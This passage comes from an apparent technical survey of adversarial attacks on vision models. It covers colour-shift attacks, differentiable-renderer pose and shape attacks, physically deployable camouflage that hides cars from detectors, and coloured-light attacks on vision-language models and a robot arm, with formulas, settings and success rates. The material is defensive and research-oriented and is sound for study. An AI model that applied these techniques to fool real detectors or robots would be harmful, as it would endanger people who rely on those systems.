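Laidlaw and Feizi's own attack, ReColorAdv, limits how far colours can shift. It applies one function to the colour of every pixel, so pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour. The function is defined on a grid of points in a colour space and interpolated between them. Laidlaw and Feizi prefer CIELUV, a space that separates lightness from colour and in which distance roughly matches the difference people see. A gradient search moves the grid points by at most 0.06 of the scale in each dimension, and a penalty discourages it from moving similar colours in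 different directions. When the grid was too fine, the attack sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple. With the chosen settings, the attack cut ResNet-32's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 3.0%. Accuracy under attack was 50.6% with pixel training and 59.2% with TRADES, another method of training against small pixel changes.

Another approach uses a colouring network to keep the new colours plausible. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, start from a network that colours black-and-white photographs, guided by hints that give the right colour at a few points. Their attack, cAdv, keeps the photograph's lightness and uses gradients to adjust the hints and their positions until the classifier returns the chosen label. It groups the image's colours into eight clusters and takes its starting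 hints from the true colours of the clusters where the network's uncertainty is lowest, so a road tends to stay grey while an umbrella may become any colour.

On ImageNet photographs, cAdv made three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19) assign the attacker's chosen label to 99.7–100% of images. The HSV shift succeeded on 1.2% of images with ResNet-50. When Bhattad and colleagues tested the cAdv images on a network other than the one they had attacked, 18–31% succeeded.

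They also tried changing the colouring network itself, which removes the restraint on colours, and the results looked unnatural. To get a car classified as a tench, a freshwater fish, the attack turned the grey road blue. To get the label "golf cart", it spread green over the picture. The classifiers had evidently learned to associate some classes with the colours that usually surround them.

ColorFool, the attack by Shamsabadi and colleagues, chooses colour shifts according to the type of object. A segmentation network, which labels each pixel by object or surface, finds people, sky, vegetation and water. ColorFool leaves people's colours unchanged, keeps the other three within ranges that look natural, and shifts everything else by random amounts with lightness fixed. Like the HSV attack, it makes up to 1,000 trials, and the shifts grow over the trials. It fooled ResNet-50 on 91.7% of ImageNet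 photographs, and the same images fooled ResNet-18 in 34.8% of cases and the older network AlexNet in 59.2%. Images made to fool AlexNet fooled ResNet-50 in only 11.4% of cases, so success on other models depends on which model the images were made to fool.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (Aydin, Sen and colleagues, 2021) moves an image's existing colours instead of choosing new ones. The method splits the image into a luminance channel and two colour channels, then lets each pixel take its colour from a slightly different place. Colours bleed a little across edges, but the luminance channel doesn't change. People are less sensitive to distortions in colour than in brightness, which image compression also relies on. Displacements found by gradient search fooled ResNet-50 on 98.1% of CIFAR-10 images and Inception-v3 on 96.1% of a set of larger photographs. Those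 figures exclude images with little colour (1,467 of the 10,000 from CIFAR-10 and 97 of the 1,000 larger photographs). The paper's text and table captions are inconsistent about which of the two tests was targeted.

Natural Color Fool takes its colours from real photographs. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, built a library with 20 sets of typical colours for each of 150 kinds of object and surface. The attack segments the image, draws a set for each kind of thing in it, and mixes the sets in proportion to area. It then applies the map

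$$x'=T(x-\mu_x)+\mu_H,\qquad T\,\Sigma_x T^{\top}=\Sigma_H,$$

where $\mu_x$ and $\Sigma_x$ are the mean and covariance of the image's colours, and $\mu_H$ and $\Sigma_H$ are those of the mixture. The matrix $T$ has only nine entries. The attack tries 50 mixtures on a substitute model, keeps the most harmful, adjusts $T$ slightly by gradient, and repeats the whole process ten times. Because one map recolours the entire picture, nothing guarantees that the sky ends up with a colour from the library's sky entries.

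Yuan and colleagues compared most of these attacks on the same 1,000 photographs. They altered each image to fool ResNet-18, then tested it on other networks, including two vision transformers, ViT-S and DeiT-S, whose architecture differs from ResNet-18's. The table gives the percentage of images each network misclassified.

| Attack | ResNet-18 (attacked) | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
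| None | 16.1 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 13.3 | 5.8 |
| HSV shift | 93.4 | 46.9 | 37.0 | 44.5 | 22.2 |
| ReColorAdv | 98.6 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 21.4 | 17.3 |
| cAdv | 100.0 | 40.8 | 41.2 | 34.4 | 30.4 |
| ColorFool | 93.0 | 27.8 | 22.9 | 35.5 | 9.2 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.9 | 72.1 | 66.7 | 53.0 | 32.8 |

All five attacks work on the network they were made for, so that column is little help in comparing them. ColorFool's 9.2% error rate on DeiT-S is only 3.4 points above the network's error rate on unattacked images. The crude HSV shift beats ColorFool on every other network in the table, and Shamsabadi and colleagues found the same in their tests. They explain that the HSV shift also recolours the regions that ColorFool protects, which are informative to the classifier. Natural Color Fool does best on the unseen networks, and it too makes large changes across the whole image.

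JPEG compression, which normally removes adversarial noise, doesn't seem to help against Natural Color Fool. Yuan and colleagues report that it made the attack more effective. Using images made for Inception-v3, errors on VGG-19 rose from 57.7% to 62.6% after compression. But compression also raised errors on unattacked images from 11.4% to 17.4%, a slightly larger increase, so these results don't show that the attack itself became more effective.

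### Removing colour as a defence

An obvious defence against these attacks is to convert every image to greyscale before classifying it. This should work almost perfectly against chroma-shift, which leaves luminance alone, so the conversion recovers the original grey picture. It fails against ReColorAdv, which can also change lightness. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network on greyscale images, and the attack still cut its accuracy from 88.3% to 4.1%. The defence's effectiveness against the HSV shift is somewhere in between, since the green pixel above would convert to a much lighter grey than the red one.

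Aydin and colleagues found that the conversion also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, from 93.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6% to 79.5% on the larger photographs. If attacks are rare, this loss would outweigh the benefit of the defence.

### Tests on recent models

The networks in those experiments are now old, and many current systems combine a vision model with a language model. *ColorBench*, by Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), tested 32 such vision-language models. The researchers took 493 images with multiple-choice questions whose answers do not depend on colour. They rotated the hue by 90, 180 or 270 degrees in the whole image, in the object the question was about, or in the largest unrelated region, which gave up to nine recoloured versions of each image. Human experts removed recolourings that looked unnatural or made almost no difference.

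A model scored a point only if it answered correctly for the original image and every recoloured version. GPT-4o scored 46.2%, Gemini 2 Flash 70.7% and the open model InternVL2.5-78B 86.2%. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score to 69.9% on the same images and questions.

These scores look worse than they are because a model must get all ten versions of a question right to pass. A model that got each version right 93% of the time, independently, would pass only 48% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and some failures are on questions the model would have got wrong in any colour. The test also uses fixed rotations rather than searching for the worst one, so its 46.2% is not comparable with VGG16's 5.7%. All three models have since been replaced by newer ones.

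Colour can also sway a model when the image shows text, though the effect depends on the model and the kind of text. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of short sentences containing both positive and negative words, and asked for the overall sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1. Colouring the positive words green or blue raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average answer by up to 0.42, and colouring the negative words red lowered it by up to 0.48. The answers of two LLaVA models moved by no more than 0.06. In longer texts with the positive words in one half and the negative words in the other, colour had no effect on Qwen2-VL-7B, whose answer always matched the sentiment of the second half. IDEFICS2-8B was more sensitive to colour in these texts than in the short sentences.

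Models that only process images still have this problem. Kihara and colleagues found in 2026 that a standard ResNet-34 lost accuracy sharply at certain hue rotations, and that its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 62.4% on greyscale versions of ImageNet photographs. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, including brightness and contrast, and found them generally not robust. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) compares the smallest colour differences that people notice with those that separate images inside current vision models, and finds that the two do not match well. This matters for attacks like ReColorAdv, which measure colour changes on a scale built around human vision, because a change that is small on that scale may be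 large for the model.

The most severe recent result comes from changing the lighting instead of editing the image. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) aimed a simulated coloured spotlight at the workspace of a robot arm controlled by SmolVLA, a model that acts on camera images and written instructions. They searched for the most disruptive combination of colour, intensity, height and width without access to the model's internals. Under ordinary lighting, the robot completed 58% to 89% of its tasks, depending on the task set. Random spotlights cut this to between 8% and 22%, and the worst one they found cut it to zero. The objects and the task stayed the same, though a strong spotlight changes shadows and brightness as well as colour.

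### When colour carries the label

A hue shift of one third turns a red traffic light green. If the model then changes its answer from "stop" to "go", the new answer is correct and should not count as a successful attack. The same shift turns a ripe tomato green. It is still a tomato, so the shift is valid for testing a model that names vegetables, but not one that identifies which tomatoes a picking robot should harvest.

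Some ImageNet classes depend partly on colour. A Granny Smith, for example, is a green apple, and most people would no longer call it a Granny Smith if its hue were rotated to red. Some of the errors that researchers count when they recolour ImageNet photographs must therefore be reasonable answers, and the published totals do not separate them out.

Natural-looking colour changes can still alter an image's meaning. A green traffic light looks normal but means the opposite of a red one. ColorFool protects the colours of skin, sky, plants and water, where people would find changes odd, but it can give a traffic light or a tomato any colour. cAdv most readily changes colours that are ambiguous to its colouring network, such as the colour of a lamp that is sometimes red and sometimes green. Natural Color Fool uses the colours of real objects, which for fruit include both ripe and unripe colours.

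The practical solution is to decide for each class whether colour matters, as Liang and colleagues did when choosing their questions, and then have people check the results. Skipping this step can also damage a model that researchers are trying to repair. Watanabe and colleagues trained their robot on images with hue shifted by any amount, and the spotlight attack almost stopped working in simulation. They then tested a real arm on picking up either a red ball or an otherwise identical blue one. The model with no special training succeeded in 78.8% of trials, while the models trained on shifted hues succeeded in at most 48.8%, about the rate expected from grasping a ball at random. When the researchers varied saturation and brightness in training but not hue, success rose to 95.0% in ordinary light and 88.8% under the spotlight.

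## Generating examples through a differentiable renderer

To turn a car round or move the camera, researchers need information that a photograph doesn't contain, such as what the far side of the car looks like. They therefore render the image from a semantic feature vector, whose numbers describe properties such as camera angle, position and shape. A differentiable renderer also computes how each pixel changes when any of these numbers changes slightly, so researchers can use attacks designed for pixels to search over these properties.

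### From the loss back to the scene

Let $\theta$ be the feature vector and $R(\theta)$ the image. If the scene has $k$ parameters and the image has $n$ pixel values, the derivatives of $R$ form a table with $n$ rows and $k$ columns, called the Jacobian $J_R(\theta)$. Each entry gives the rate at which one pixel value changes with one parameter. The network's own gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. The chain rule combines the two:

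$$\nabla_\theta L(R(\theta),y)=J_R(\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla_x L(x,y),\qquad x=R(\theta).$$

For each parameter, the chain rule multiplies the parameter's effect on every pixel by that pixel's effect on the loss, then sums the results. A small turn of the camera changes many pixels. Some of those changes raise the loss and others lower it, and the search adjusts the camera according to the net effect.

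An ordinary renderer does not provide the Jacobian. For each pixel, it finds the surface nearest the camera and copies that surface's colour. When the edge of a car crosses the centre of a pixel, the pixel jumps from the car's colour to the road's, but smaller movements of the edge leave it unchanged. The gradient therefore doesn't indicate where to move the edge.

Researchers have worked around this in several ways. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tried a renderer that replaces the jump with a gradual change, which somewhat reduces image quality. Jain and colleagues used Redner, a ray tracer that can differentiate an image with respect to camera pose, geometry, materials and lighting. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) derived the gradients by hand for a simplified model of light and ignored changes in which surfaces the camera can see.

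An attacker can also work without a differentiable renderer by moving each parameter slightly up and slightly down, rendering both images and comparing the losses. This method, called finite differences, takes two renders per parameter at every step. That is practical for the six numbers that describe an object's position and rotation, but not for a surface with thousands of corner points.

### Converting a pixel attack

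Jain and colleagues give a recipe that turns any pixel attack into an attack on the scene:

1. Replace the pixel disturbance $\delta$ with a change $\pi$ to the scene.
2. Replace $x+\delta$ with $\theta+\pi$, which the renderer then turns into an image.
3. Use the chain rule for every gradient that passes through the renderer.

In the smallest-disturbance problem, for example, the attacker now looks for the scene change of least size $\nu(\pi)$, under some norm $\nu$, that alters the label:

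$$\pi^*=\arg\min_{\pi}\big\{\nu(\pi): F(R(\theta+\pi))\neq F(R(\theta))\big\}.$$

Jain and colleagues converted three attacks. Let $\Phi_i$ be the logit for class $i$, $y$ the correct class, and

$$g_k=J_R(\theta_k)^{\top}\,\nabla_x\Phi_y(R(\theta_k))$$

the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to the scene at step $k$. Semantic iterative FGSM (si-FGSM) and semantic gradient descent (sGD), a variant of PGD, are then

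$$\text{si-FGSM:}\quad \theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k),$$

$$\text{sGD:}\quad \theta_{k+1}=\Pi_{B(\theta_0,\varepsilon)}\big(\theta_k-\alpha\, g_k\big).$$

The paper has plus signs where these formulas have minus signs. A plus sign is right for a loss that grows as the model gets worse, as in ordinary FGSM. But Jain and colleagues define their loss as the raw score of the correct class, so adding its gradient would make the model more confident in the right answer. The attacker has to subtract the gradient instead. Accuracy fell in the experiments, so the code presumably does this or something equivalent.

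Because si-FGSM keeps only the sign of the gradient, every parameter moves by its full step size each time. The researchers therefore set a separate step size for each kind of parameter. When attacking VGG-16, they used 0.15 radians for pose and 0.002 for vertices, the corner points of the object's surface. In sGD, a parameter moves further when the gradient is steeper, and the projection $\Pi$ keeps the scene within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its starting point, as in PGD.

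The semantic Carlini-Wagner attack (sCW) solves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \|\pi\|_2+c\cdot\max\Big(\Phi_y(R(\theta+\pi))-\max_{i\neq y}\Phi_i(R(\theta+\pi)),\,0\Big),$$

with $c=0.1$. The penalty reaches zero once a wrong class overtakes the correct one. This version, too, differs from the printed one, which has the two scores the other way round and suits an attack aimed at one chosen class. The experiments accepted any wrong answer. With the correct class put into the printed formula, the penalty would be zero from the start and the search would have no reason to change the scene.

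### One camera angle and two pixels

Suppose a camera circles a bus, $\theta$ is its angle from the front, and the image has only two pixels. The first pixel is bright when the camera faces the front of the bus, and the second is bright when it faces the side, so the renderer is $R(\theta)=(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$. A classifier gives "bus" the score $2x_1-x_2$ and always gives "boat" a score of 1.

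At 0.3 radians the image is (0.96, 0.30) and "bus" scores 1.62. The Jacobian is (−0.30, 0.96), the score's gradient with respect to the pixels is (2, −1), and the chain rule gives

$$2\times(-0.30)+(-1)\times 0.96\approx -1.55.$$

A larger angle lowers the score. With a step of 0.15, si-FGSM moves the camera to 0.45, 0.60 and then 0.75 radians, and the score falls to 1.37, 1.09 and 0.78. The classifier labels the third image "boat". With the printed plus sign, the first step would go to 0.15 radians and the score would rise to 1.83.

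With a step size of 0.2 and a bound of 0.4, sGD's first step moves the camera by 0.31 radians, to 0.61. The second would move it to 1.00, but the projection stops it at 0.70, where "bus" scores 0.89 and the label has already changed.

A pixel attack can fool the classifier on the same image with a smaller change. Moving each pixel by 0.21 gives (0.75, 0.51), which the classifier also labels a boat, while the smallest rotation that works, to about 0.64 radians, changes the second pixel by 0.30. No camera angle produces the image (0.75, 0.51), because the squares of the two pixel values in a rendered image always add up to 1. The renderer rules out most ways of fooling the model, and those that remain usually require a larger change in the pixels.

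### Results on rendered objects

Jain and colleagues tested the three attacks on twelve classes from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models, including car, bus, boat and helmet. They retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 network on 12,843 rendered images and tested it on 3,670 more. Each attack ran for five steps and could change the camera pose and the vertices.

For comparison, they also tried five poses per image, chosen without gradients, and counted a success if any of them fooled the model. Some poses were random, and others came from a Halton sequence, which spreads points evenly over a range. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy in per cent.

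| Search | Pose and vertices | Pose only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| sCW | 48.5 | 54.3 |
| si-FGSM | 52.9 | 61.5 |
| sGD | 65.7 | 74.1 |
| Five random poses, within 0.75 radians | – | 58.2 |
| Five Halton poses, within 0.75 radians | – | 27.4 |
| Five random poses, within 0.3 radians | – | 83.0 |
| Five Halton poses, within 0.3 radians | – | 75.7 |

Most of the damage comes from pose. Changing only the vertices left accuracy between 86% and 90%.

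Accuracy varied widely between classes, which the averages do not show. All three gradient attacks reduced accuracy on buses from 96.9% to zero, while VGG-16 still recognised at least 83% of aeroplanes. Wide random sampling also reduced accuracy on buses to zero, so finding that weakness did not require gradients.

### Gradients against sampling

Wide Halton sampling did far more damage than any gradient attack, which counts against the argument that gradients find better examples. The last column of the table gives the fairest comparison, since the samplers did not change the vertices. In that column, even random poses did more damage than si-FGSM and sGD.

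Cars make up 42% of the test images and account for about two thirds of the difference between Halton sampling and the full sCW attack. But Halton sampling also produces lower average accuracy when all twelve classes count equally, at 26.5% against 37.9% for sCW. It also scored highest on the researchers' own measure of how useful the images would be for retraining.

Jain and colleagues reply that sampling is inefficient. It has to render five images and run the network on each to get one counterexample, and a single random sample might not fool the model, whereas their attacks optimise one example directly. But their attacks also took five steps, each requiring a render, a run of the network and a backward pass through both, so they needed at least as much computation per image. Single samples weren't especially weak, either. If the five Halton poses were independent, each would have to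 fool the model at least 23% of the time on average to bring accuracy down to 27.4%.

A wider search range doesn't explain the result. Five si-FGSM steps of 0.15 can turn the camera by up to 0.75 radians, or 43 degrees, in either direction, which is the same range the wide samples cover. In the ResNet-50 experiments, the step was 0.45, so the attack could turn the camera by up to 129 degrees. The attack reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 46.8%, while Halton sampling, limited to 43 degrees, reduced it to 38.3%.

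It is less clear why Halton poses did so much better than random ones over the same range. The gap of 31 percentage points on VGG-16 is larger than any difference between the gradient attacks. The gap could depend heavily on which five poses the Halton sequence happened to supply.

Local optima probably account for some of the gradient attacks' weakness. A gradient describes only the poses close to the current one, so a search that follows it can stop where every small move helps the model, even if a pose 30 degrees away would be much worse for it. When Alcorn and colleagues plotted how the network Inception-v3 classified a fire truck as it turned, they found small regions of correct answers scattered among errors. Five separate guesses can fall on different sides of such a region, while a gradient search that starts inside has to move out of it gradually.

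Gradients can still help with harder goals. Alcorn and colleagues searched for poses that would make Inception-v3 give one particular wrong label. Random search found such a pose in 78% of trials, gradient descent with finite differences in 92%, and gradient descent through the differentiable renderer in only 32%. The researchers found the renderer's approximate gradients surprisingly noisy, but warn that the 32% is not directly comparable with the other figures. Finite differences also took more renders than random search, which tried one new pose per step. The finite-difference search adjusted nine numbers, so each of its 100 steps took 18 renders, or 1,800 in total.

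Little searching is needed when any wrong answer counts and any pose is allowed. Alcorn and colleagues placed 30 traffic-related objects at random positions and angles, and for the median object Inception-v3 was right in only 3.09% of poses. Many of the random poses, such as a school bus on its roof, fall outside what a carmaker would consider valid. But small rotations also caused errors. The smallest change in pitch that made the model misclassify an object it had classified correctly was typically about 8 degrees, slightly less than one si-FGSM step.

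Anyone using a gradient attack on only a few pose parameters should first check that it beats sampling with the same number of renders. Sampling gets much worse as the number of parameters grows, because a few guesses can't cover the space, so a differentiable renderer has a clearer advantage when there are many parameters.

### Do the images fool other models?

The images that Jain and colleagues made for VGG-16 also fooled ResNet-50, though less often. Its accuracy fell to 58.8% on the sCW images, 62.1% on those from si-FGSM and 71.6% on those from sGD. The si-FGSM images made for ResNet-50 reduced VGG-16's accuracy to 50.9%, slightly lower than the images made for VGG-16 itself did. The larger steps used for ResNet-50 may explain this, since they can move the camera three times as far.

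The two networks failed on different objects. VGG-16 recognised no buses and 63.5% of boats on the sCW images made for it, while ResNet-50 recognised 85.8% of the buses and only 8.5% of the boats.

Transfer rates need to be compared with error rates on random poses. Alcorn and colleagues report that 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence also fooled AlexNet. But AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects, so choosing poses that fooled Inception-v3 made almost no difference. The result is better evidence that both networks are bad at unusual poses than that an attack on one transfers to the other. Similarly, interpreting ResNet-50's 58.8% requires its accuracy on a single random pose, but Jain and colleagues give only the result for the best of five.

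### Moving cars in a street scene

Jain and colleagues used si-FGSM to attack SqueezeDet, an object detector that draws boxes around cars and buses. They took images from Virtual KITTI, a set of computer-generated street scenes, and processed them with 3D-SDN, a system of neural networks that infers a 3D description from an image and then regenerates the image from that description. The attack can edit the description before the image is regenerated.

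They measured recall, the share of objects found, and mean average precision (mAP), which also penalises false boxes given high confidence. Without an attack, recall was 100% and mAP was 99.4. Altering only colour, weather, foliage, position, rotation or mesh barely changed mAP, which stayed between 98.2 and 99.7, but combining changes had a larger effect.

| What the attack changed | mAP |
|---|---|
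| Nothing | 99.4 |
| Rotation and mesh | 98.7 |
| Translation and rotation | 82.0 |
| Translation and mesh | 80.8 |
| Translation, rotation and mesh | 65.9 |

Every combination that worked included translation, but moving the cars without changing anything else left mAP at 99.2, so this detector would have passed a test that varied one feature at a time.

Recall stayed at 100% in every combination, which suggests that the attack mostly caused false or badly ranked boxes. In one example, the detector detected pedestrians on a road that had none. In another, it missed a grey car in the foreground, which doesn't fit 100% recall unless the pictures and the table used different confidence thresholds.

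The same images lowered the mAP of a second detector, YOLOv3, only from 91.3 to 87.5. The detection experiments had no sampling baseline, so they can't show whether random movements of the same size would have been as effective as si-FGSM.

The renderer, 3D-SDN, left visible artefacts even when it reproduced a scene without changes, so the researchers first retrained SqueezeDet on 6,339 images that had already passed through 3D-SDN. The artefacts alone therefore don't explain the drop from 99.4 to 65.9, but the result applies to a detector trained on 3D-SDN's pictures, which may behave differently from one trained on photographs. Survey participants also rated these street scenes as less realistic than the objects rendered with Redner.

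### Lighting, materials and shape

Changing the lighting did not affect VGG-16's accuracy on ShapeNet, and Jain and colleagues left it out of their tables. Other researchers have fooled classifiers with lighting, so the null result probably reflects that experiment more than lighting in general.

In an early test, *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) used a differentiable renderer to change surface normals (the direction each bit of surface faces), lighting and material, and allowed no RGB value to move by more than 18 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the percentage of ShapeNet images on which each attack succeeded.

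| What the attack changed | AlexNet | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Surface normals | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Lighting | 29.6 | 14.2 |
| Material | 18.9 | 3.4 |
| Normals, lighting and material | 94.4 | 94.9 |

The normals gave the attack a separate direction to adjust at every pixel, so it could make local changes much as a pixel attack does. Lighting and material affect the whole object, so changing them is a harder way to fool a model while keeping every pixel close to its original value. With Blender, a more realistic renderer that doesn't provide gradients, the attack could adjust only 14 numbers for colour, position, rotation and lighting. It succeeded on 14 of 102 images against AlexNet and 6 against ResNet-34, while pixel attacks with the same number of steps succeeded on 99 and 102.

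Zeng and colleagues also tried to reproduce successful pixel attacks by adjusting the scene. With AlexNet, only 8 of 233 images kept the wrong label, and most of the others returned to the correct one. They suggest using this as a defence by estimating the scene behind a suspicious image, rendering it again, and classifying the result.

Zeng and colleagues' low success rates do not conflict with the large drops that Jain and colleagues report. Zeng and colleagues wanted changes that nobody would notice, while turning the camera by 43 degrees makes an obvious difference. They did see features interact in a similar way. In one image, rotation alone had little effect, but adding it to a colour change lowered the model's confidence in the correct answer by a further 26 percentage points.

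Liu and colleagues dropped the limit on pixels and bounded the lighting and shape directly. They described the light with 147 coefficients of spherical harmonics, smooth patterns on a sphere that add up to a lighting environment much as sine waves add up to a sound. Using only the smoother patterns keeps the light fairly natural. The attack then follows

$$U\leftarrow U-\gamma\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial I}\frac{\partial I}{\partial U},$$

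where $U$ is the lighting, $I$ the image and $C$ a cost that falls as the correct class loses probability. For shape, the same rule moves the vertices, which changes the surface normals and hence the shading.

Under changed lighting, ResNet-101's top label for a T-shirt became "miniskirt", with 28% confidence against 21% for "T-shirt". A slightly reshaped banana was labelled "slug" with 91% confidence. Liu and colleagues needed a few seconds to generate each example, compared with the 12 minutes reported by Zeng and colleagues.

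Gradients seem worth the extra computation here. Within the same bounds, optimised lights and shapes fooled the classifier more often than random ones, and the shapes had more than 10,000 vertices to adjust. Restricting the lighting to realistic skies, which took only three parameters, made successful attacks harder to find. An experiment with only a few lighting controls may therefore find no adversarial examples where one with 147 would.

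Changes in lighting also work from more viewpoints than changes in shape. Liu and colleagues optimised each attack for five views of an object and tested it on others. The lighting changes fooled the classifier in 64.2% of the new views, compared with 3.6% for the shape changes.

*MeshAdv* (2018) also changes the shape of objects, and focuses on objects with little surface pattern, where an added texture would stand out. The paper then renders the altered objects with a second, photorealistic renderer. The attack cannot differentiate through this renderer and has to estimate its settings. The objects still fool the classifier, so at least some of the changes do not depend on quirks of the original renderer.

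### Scenes rebuilt from photographs

The methods above need a 3D model of the object. More recent attacks build one from photographs. ViewFool, one of the differentiable rendering attacks surveyed in *RenderBender* (2024), used 100 images of each object to train a neural network to render it from new angles. In ViewFool's tests, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 was more robust to changes of viewpoint than ResNet-50.

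Gaussian splatting is a faster alternative. It represents an object as many soft-edged ellipsoids and adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until they reproduce the photographs. The rendering is differentiable, so an attack can send gradients back to the object's surface. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses Gaussian splatting to design camouflage patterns that stop detectors recognising a car. People would notice the paint but still recognise the car.

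Standard splatting stores colours that vary with the viewing angle, because shadows and reflections in the photographs do. The attack therefore produced a pattern that changed with the viewing angle, which real paint could not reproduce. Lou and colleagues fixed this by separating the surface's own colour from the light that falls on it, which also allowed them to test the pattern under new lighting.

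In simulation, averaged over weather, distance and viewing angle, the camouflage reduced the average precision of YOLOv3, the detector it targeted, from 52.5% to 2.3%. Across six detectors, the mean fell from 61.3% to 6.8%. The drop was much smaller for two larger vision models, DINO (89.9% to 74.2%) and GLIP (93.9% to 67.5%).

They then put the pattern on a 1:24 scale toy car and took about 1,200 photographs. YOLOv3's average precision fell from 91.3% to 28.4%, a 69% reduction. The reduction in simulation was 96%, though the viewing conditions also differed. The paper reports a margin of 6.1 percentage points over the best earlier method, but its results include another method, ACTIVE, that lowered precision to 32.8%, which makes the margin 4.4 points.

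Local optima appeared in this work too. Earlier attacks minimised the average detection score over all views, and all of them failed from the same difficult angles. Lou and colleagues suggest that gradients from the easy views dominate early on and lead the search to a pattern that never works from the difficult ones. When they sampled difficult views more often, the detector's mean precision fell from 9.7% to 6.8%.

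In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) left the object unchanged and searched for small patches of coloured light that would cause errors in models trained on images and text. They considered the problem unsuitable for gradients, so they used a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best candidates. Four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions, correctly labelled 93% to 98% of 300 photographs before the light was added digitally, and 11% to 36% afterwards. LLaVA-1.6, which answers questions about images, went from 64% of answers correct to 26%. All the tested models date from 2024 or earlier.

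The physical test used short videos of household objects under real coloured light. Some models mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control. The digital results did not predict which versions of CLIP would be most vulnerable. OpenAI's version had done worst digitally but was among the harder ones to fool on video, while EVA-CLIP had done best digitally but often failed on video. The digital test simulated light by laying a half-transparent shape over the photograph, which does not reproduce how real light falls on curved and shiny surfaces.

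### From render to photograph

An error on a rendered image matters more if the model would make the same error on a photograph of that scene. Alcorn and colleagues first checked for obvious differences between renders and photographs. Inception-v3 recognised 83.2% of their rendered objects in ordinary poses, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet photographs, so rendering alone did not lower its accuracy. They also made 116 pairs of photographs and matching renders, and judged that most of the renders would pass for real if shown alone. These checks covered familiar poses, but the attack mostly searches unfamiliar ones.

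Liu and colleagues also tested whether training on rendered images helps a classifier recognise photographs. They took 500 photographs of oranges under patterns of projected light. A classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, recognised 4.6% of them. Adding 100 rendered images to its training data raised this to 40.4% when the lighting in the renders was random and 65.8% when it was adversarial. The rendered lighting evidently had something in common with real lighting, though the test covered only oranges in a laboratory.

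Yuan and Zhang (2026) compared renders with photographs more directly in *AdvScene*. They rebuilt seven real scenes with Gaussian splatting and gave one object in each an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to cause a wrong label. They also attached a printed copy of the patch to the real object, photographed it, and rendered the reconstructed scene from the same camera position as each photograph. The attack succeeded in 45.26% of the photographs and 45.96% of the renders.

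That agreement is partly luck, because errors at different distances cancel out. The table compares success rates in per cent for some of the viewing conditions. The last column is for a simpler method that pastes a geometrically adjusted patch onto a render of the clean scene.

| Distance and angle from head-on | Photographs | Reconstructed scene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
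| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.2 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| 1 to 3 m, under 15° | 60.7 | 63.7 | 44.5 |
| 3 m or more, under 15° | 24.7 | 42.2 | 13.9 |
| 3 m or more, 15° to 45° | 20.2 | 34.8 | 8.3 |

Building the patch into the scene helps at close range. From a sharp angle, the pasted patch seemed to work most of the time, while the real one almost never did. But beyond three metres, the reconstruction overstated the attack's success by 15 to 17 percentage points. Yuan and Zhang think this is because the object fills fewer pixels at that range, so small errors in the reconstruction or the camera position matter more. They restrict their main conclusions to shorter distances, but a car has to recognise a stop sign from much further away.

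## Separating class content from nuisance content

Colour attacks and renderers require someone to decide in advance which properties of an image can change without changing its label. A network can instead learn to split an image into class content, which determines the label, and nuisance content, which doesn't. An attacker then searches for changes to the nuisance content alone that fool the image model. However, the network's split can differ from the one a person would make.

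### Entropy and mutual information

Researchers describe this split using information theory. The entropy of a label $y$ measures how uncertain it is, in bits:

$$H(y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

If half the photographs in a set show cats and half show dogs, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is the average drop in that uncertainty when someone learns a feature $z$:

$$I(y;z)=H(y)-H(y\mid z),$$

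where $H(y\mid z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $z$ is known.

Suppose each photograph has two features. The shape of the ears always matches the animal, so it carries 1 bit about the label. The background matches in 90% of photographs, because most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. Knowing the background leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label, so it carries 0.53 bits. Together the two features carry 1 bit, not 1.53, because the shape of the ears already determines the label.

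Now suppose that every cat in the training set is indoors and every dog outdoors. Each feature carries 1 bit, and a classifier can label every training image correctly using only the background. If later photographs have random backgrounds, that classifier does no better than chance, although the ears still show which animal it is.

### Swapping the variables that a classifier ignores

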